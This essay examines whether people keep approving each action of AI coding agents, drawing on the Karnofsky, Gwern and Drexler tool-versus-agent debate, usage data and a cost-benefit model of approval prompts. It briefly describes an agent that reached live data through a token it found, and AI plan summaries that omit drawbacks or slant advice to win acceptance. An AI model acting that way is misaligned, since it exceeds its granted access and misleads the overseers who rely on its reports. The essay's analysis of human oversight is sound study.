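Few users seem to have gone back to approving every command after publicised losses. Writers on AI risk were arguing in the 2010s about whether people would keep control of an AI system's individual actions, long before there were users to observe.

### Tools, agents and services

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012) that advanced AI should advise people and leave the actions to them. He thought the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of very advanced AI, had overlooked this option. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver then decides whether to take it. A reader reposted this passage as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute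 Objection 2*.

Karnofsky defined tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would score best on a chosen measure. A tool then summarises the result for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Because most software keeps the calculation separate from what follows, he expected that programmers could usually build the tool, which he thought would be much safer and still extremely useful.

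This is stricter than any setting in today's coding products, because the person performs each action instead of permitting it. But Karnofsky did allow a tool to collect data through a fixed set of safe, simple actions, and its developers to drop particular human reviews of data collection once those steps had proved to work as intended. Manual approval in Claude Code is fairly close to this relaxed version, since the agent reads project files freely and asks before most other things.

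Critics doubted that the person's role would matter much. One reader of the repost sketched a tool that works out how to achieve "peace on earth", reports its leading action and invites the user to press Enter. In the sketch, only crickets are left two years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, argued in a separate *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that tools would be about as hard to specify and make safe as agents, according to the *Tool AI* page on LessWrong, the forum where the debate took place.

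In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern argued that having people approve every action would be unstable. His technical reason was that an AI that can act can also learn better, for instance by choosing which data to examine. Records of how people use coding agents don't test that claim. His other reason was that people want results rather than advice. For example, a driver would rather reach the destination than get excellent directions. He also expected users to check a tool's answers less as they used and trusted it more.

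Gwern's argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose an agent works for six minutes on the failing test from the first section, and the developer spends three minutes answering 18 prompts. A model that works twice as fast cuts the job from nine minutes to six, which raises approval's share of the time from a third to half. Even an instant model can't get the job below the three minutes spent on approval.

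In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a bounded task. Some of these services could be agents, but a single agent with broad goals would not be necessary. He distinguished three roles for people in AI research: participating in the process, which may delay it; guiding it by setting objectives and assessing results; and monitoring it in order to intervene. Approving each step is a form of participation, which he considered optional. But he was discussing basic AI research, and he wrote that applications with direct effects on the world raise different concerns.

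Karnofsky's proposal therefore needs people to go on deciding about each action, Gwern predicts that they won't, and Drexler's account can do without it.

### The argument from coding agents

The case that coding agents have proved Gwern right has four premises:

1. Users could approve each step.
2. Many of them stop, or keep clicking without reading.
3. They stop because approval costs them more than it seems to return.
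4. The same costs will apply where the stakes are higher.

If all four hold, people will also stop approving steps where mistakes do much more harm. The evidence of what users did is fairly good, but the explanation based on the effort of approving each step is harder to test, and the claim about higher stakes is a prediction.

### Whether users had a real choice

Vendors and employers make many of these choices. Cursor moved some users to automated review through a pre-ticked box, and Anthropic reports that Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" on the prompt itself, when the user is most annoyed by the interruption. Users would probably create fewer allow rules if they had to open a settings menu to do it.

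But until August 2026, Claude Code's default favoured Karnofsky's side, and the quarter of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode did so because somebody had chosen it.

A better objection is that users could click on each prompt but often couldn't judge it. A prompt that shows `python3 setup.py` gives the user no basis for a decision. If people stopped approving each step because the prompts were unreadable, the evidence counts against those prompts, not against step-by-step approval itself. Yan's experiment suggests that unreadable prompts are part of the explanation. Participants who saw plain-English requests did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they still approved about 40% of the actions nobody had asked for.

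### What people stopped doing

A sizeable minority of users still approve each step. More than a third of Claude Code users had never used bypass mode or saved a shell rule from a prompt. In one survey, most practitioners don't give agents access to sensitive data in advance. Users also reject 39% of plans.

Some users who saved rules gave up very little control. Step-by-step approval is for consequential actions, and a rule for `npm test` after ten harmless runs follows the same logic as Karnofsky's exception for steps that have proved reliable. But a rule for `python` followed by anything approves programs that the model hasn't written yet. Only broad rules like this, bypass mode and unread approvals are good evidence for Gwern's argument.

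In a 2012 comment on Karnofsky's post, a systems administrator described a careful way to grant autonomy. He would write a tool that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible. He called this a natural progression, but he applied it to processes he already understood, and he said he had needed long experience and many errors to learn to do it without making a mess. A developer who lets an agent run all Python commands in the first week has skipped the stage of checking that it is reliable.

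Experienced users also seem to want agents to ask fewer questions, but not to stop asking. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred an agent to check in at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened, so at most eight wanted more frequent checks. The sample is tiny, but developers in a study that Salerno and colleagues cite similarly wanted clear limits on an AI system's authority and wanted to make the consequential decisions themselves.

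### What an approval costs

Anthropic writes that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. If a developer who costs $100 an hour answers 100 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, the prompts take 1,000 seconds and cost about $28 a day, or 28 cents each.

The return depends on how often a prompt is dangerous, how much the mistake would cost, and how often the developer would catch it. If *p* is the chance that a prompt is dangerous, *L* the loss if the command runs, and *q* the share of dangerous commands that the developer refuses, then approval pays when

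*q* × *p* × *L* > $0.278.

The expected loss per prompt is *p* × *L*. A developer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, breaks even when that loss is $0.278 ÷ 0.136, or about $2.04. At the automated reviewer's catch rate of 89%, the break-even loss is about $0.31. The last column of the table shows these thresholds as odds, for a mistake that would cost $10,000.

| Time per prompt | Share of dangerous commands caught | Expected loss per prompt at break-even | Break-even odds of a $10,000 loss |
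|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 13.6% | $0.41 | 1 in 24,500 |
| 10 seconds | 13.6% | $2.04 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 10 seconds | 89% | $0.31 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 70 seconds | 13.6% | $14.30 | 1 in 700 |
| 70 seconds | 89% | $2.18 | 1 in 4,600 |

At 100 prompts a day, odds of 1 in 4,900 mean the agent proposes a $10,000 mistake about every 49 working days. If it proposes them less often than that, a developer who reads prompts no better than the testers loses money by answering them. A developer who catches 89% of the mistakes still saves money by answering prompts if the agent proposes one every 320 working days.

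The time per prompt matters as much as the catch rate. Shukla and colleagues put an unnecessary check-in at two seconds of a developer's time, which is about what a reflexive click takes. The 70-second rows add a minute for getting back to other work. Nobody seems to have measured that minute for coding agents, but if it's realistic, most of the time lost to a prompt comes from the interruption, so reading faster won't help much.

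Fatigue makes later approvals less worthwhile. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a ten-second approval is worth the time only if at least one prompt in 1,800 would cause a $10,000 loss. Approving by hand adds even less for someone who already has an automated reviewer. The testers caught six commands out of 1,053 that the reviewer had missed, so adding an equally careful human check is worth the time only if at least about one prompt in 205 would cause such a loss.

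The calculation leaves out some benefits of reviewing each step. Twelve of the 21 engineers in the *Hedwig* survey worried that agents were eroding their understanding of their own code. Reading each step may slow that erosion, though a shell command teaches less than the code does. The calculation also omits the downside of refusing harmless commands.

Few users have done this arithmetic, and it doesn't prove that they stopped approving each step because the effort outweighed the benefit. They may instead have become habituated to the prompts, which would happen regardless of the effort or benefit. Some direct testimony supports the effort explanation. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks entirely, but the claim comes from a product announcement and Gusto is a customer. Salerno and colleagues found that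 practitioners adjust their scrutiny to time pressure, trust and the consequences of an action, which is roughly what people weighing effort against benefit would do.

Users also have trouble judging whether approving each step is worthwhile. They notice every interruption, but when they refuse a dangerous command, they seldom learn what it would have done. Approval can therefore seem worthless to a user who benefits from it. It may also be as worthless as it seems, and outsiders can't tell whether it is, because nobody has published how often the action behind an ordinary approval prompt would cause a loss of $10,000.

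### When the loss is larger

Approving a step takes the same effort at higher stakes, but catching a mistake prevents a larger loss. When a mistake costs $1 million instead of $10,000, even a reader as careless as the testers breaks even if one prompt in 490,000 is bad. By this calculation, users who stop approving code edits should still approve bank transfers, even though each approval takes just as much effort.

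Most code edits are easy to undo, so it is often sensible to stop approving each one. Emails and payments are harder to undo, so evidence from coding probably overstates how readily people would stop approving them.

There are three replies, and I find the first the most convincing because it doesn't require anyone to be lazy.

Users don't learn from everyday experience to guard against rare losses. A developer who answers 100 prompts on each of 250 working days a year would meet a mistake that occurs once in 490,000 prompts about once in 20 years. Approving each step would be worth the effort for that whole time, but it would seem unnecessary day to day.

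The loss also often falls on someone other than the person answering the prompt, as it did on the rental companies that used PocketOS. If a $10,000 loss costs that person only $100 in lost time and embarrassment, reviewing prompts as carefully as the testers did is worthwhile for them only when at least one prompt in 49 is bad.

The stakes can also rise without warning. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a token that gave it control over live data. A user may choose a setting that suits the job but is wrong for what the agent can reach.

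Gwern's examples go beyond code. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings. A human check can therefore make the results worse once the machine is good enough.

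The comparison is limited because the player and the program have the same clear aim, which is to win. A coding agent often lacks full information about what its user wants, and misjudging that was the most common mistake of Anthropic's automated reviewer. As models improve, people could become unnecessary for judging whether a command works long before they become unnecessary for judging whether it is what they wanted.

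Gwern also cites indications that operational pressure was turning the human overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps. If so, people can stop paying attention even when lives are at stake. But he attributes the pressure to a shortage of pilots, so the example is weak evidence about what a person with enough time would do.

Drexler expected AI to take over fast, tactical decisions while people kept the high-level ones, where stakes are greater and urgency is lower. He argued that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that someone in a hurry could scan the list and make a quick, gut choice. That last part is the weakest, since tired users answer permission prompts the same way. Choosing like this works only if every option on the list is acceptable.

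The arithmetic supports the rest of his argument if the important decisions are few. Someone who gets two requests a week, each of which could lose $1 million, can spend ten minutes on each. That review costs about $17 per request, and at an 89% catch rate it saves more than it costs if more than one request in about 53,000 is bad. The same person can't spend ten minutes on each of 100 prompts a day, which would take more than 16 hours.

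Much therefore depends on whether products can pick out the few requests worth reviewing. Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built, tries to learn this from a developer's past approvals, refusals and corrections. In a test with 11 write operations, a judge model decided that a cautious user would need to see four. Hedwig stopped at all four and at two others, while Claude Code, with the same preferences written into its instructions, stopped at two of the four. For a permissive user, who needed no checks, Hedwig still stopped four times. The developer histories were invented, and 11 operations are too few to show much.

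Another problem with learning from approvals is that developers may not read what they approve. Five approvals on a file make Hedwig less likely to ask about it again, even if the developer clicked through all five. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which could help if it can tell whether the developer is reading or just waiting.

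### Supplying steps and supplying goals

People in this debate tend to conflate the claim that users stop authorising the steps an agent takes with the claim that they stop supplying its goals, meaning what it should achieve and what counts as finished. A user can stop authorising steps completely and still supply all the goals.

In Gwern's examples, users still want a particular photo found or a particular destination reached, and object only to doing the steps in between. In Karnofsky's similar example, drivers following Google Maps turn by turn rarely judge each turn, even while steering, but they still chose where to go.

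The coding evidence is also mainly about steps. People made most of the planning decisions in Anthropic's sessions and left most of the execution to Claude. At Nuro, according to Anthropic, agents work overnight to improve scores on evaluation metrics, and engineers review the resulting changes in the morning. The agents choose what to try, but the company sets the goal of raising those scores. At Adobe, an agent builds and checks changes to the company's pricing and promotional pages before engineers receive them. In Drexler's terms, these people have given up participation and kept guidance.

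On this reading, approval has moved to plans and results, and a user who rejects a plan exercises more control than one who approves 40 commands. This is a good reply to the claim that the settings data prove people are giving up control. But people often review finished work hastily, and even a careful review won't reveal an action that left no trace in the result. Plans can also mislead. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that an AI system's summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light. In *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases. Anyone would reject the first as worded, but a real plan may not put it so plainly.

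Drexler suggested a partial remedy, in which developers train an advisory system only on how well things would go if people accepted its advice. Training it to produce good results overall would also reward it for persuading people to accept the advice. He added that competition for users may still favour appealing advice over correct advice.

Steps and goals aren't fully separate either, because people seldom state a goal completely. The web users whom Huq and colleagues observed added preferences only after seeing what the agent was about to do, and the user who asked to have old branches cleaned up hadn't said which copies to include. Each prompt lets the user fill in a missing part of the goal. Without prompts, the agent or its reviewer infers the missing part, so people who stop authorising steps also hand over some details of their goals, usually without deciding to.

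There is much less evidence on whether people hand over whole goals. Scheduled jobs are the most likely place to find it. Someone may set up a nightly task in March and forget about it by September, while the agent keeps pursuing the original goal. Anthropic's study of who makes which decisions covers interactive sessions, in which a person gives the instructions, so it can't show how often an agent works towards something that nobody currently wants.
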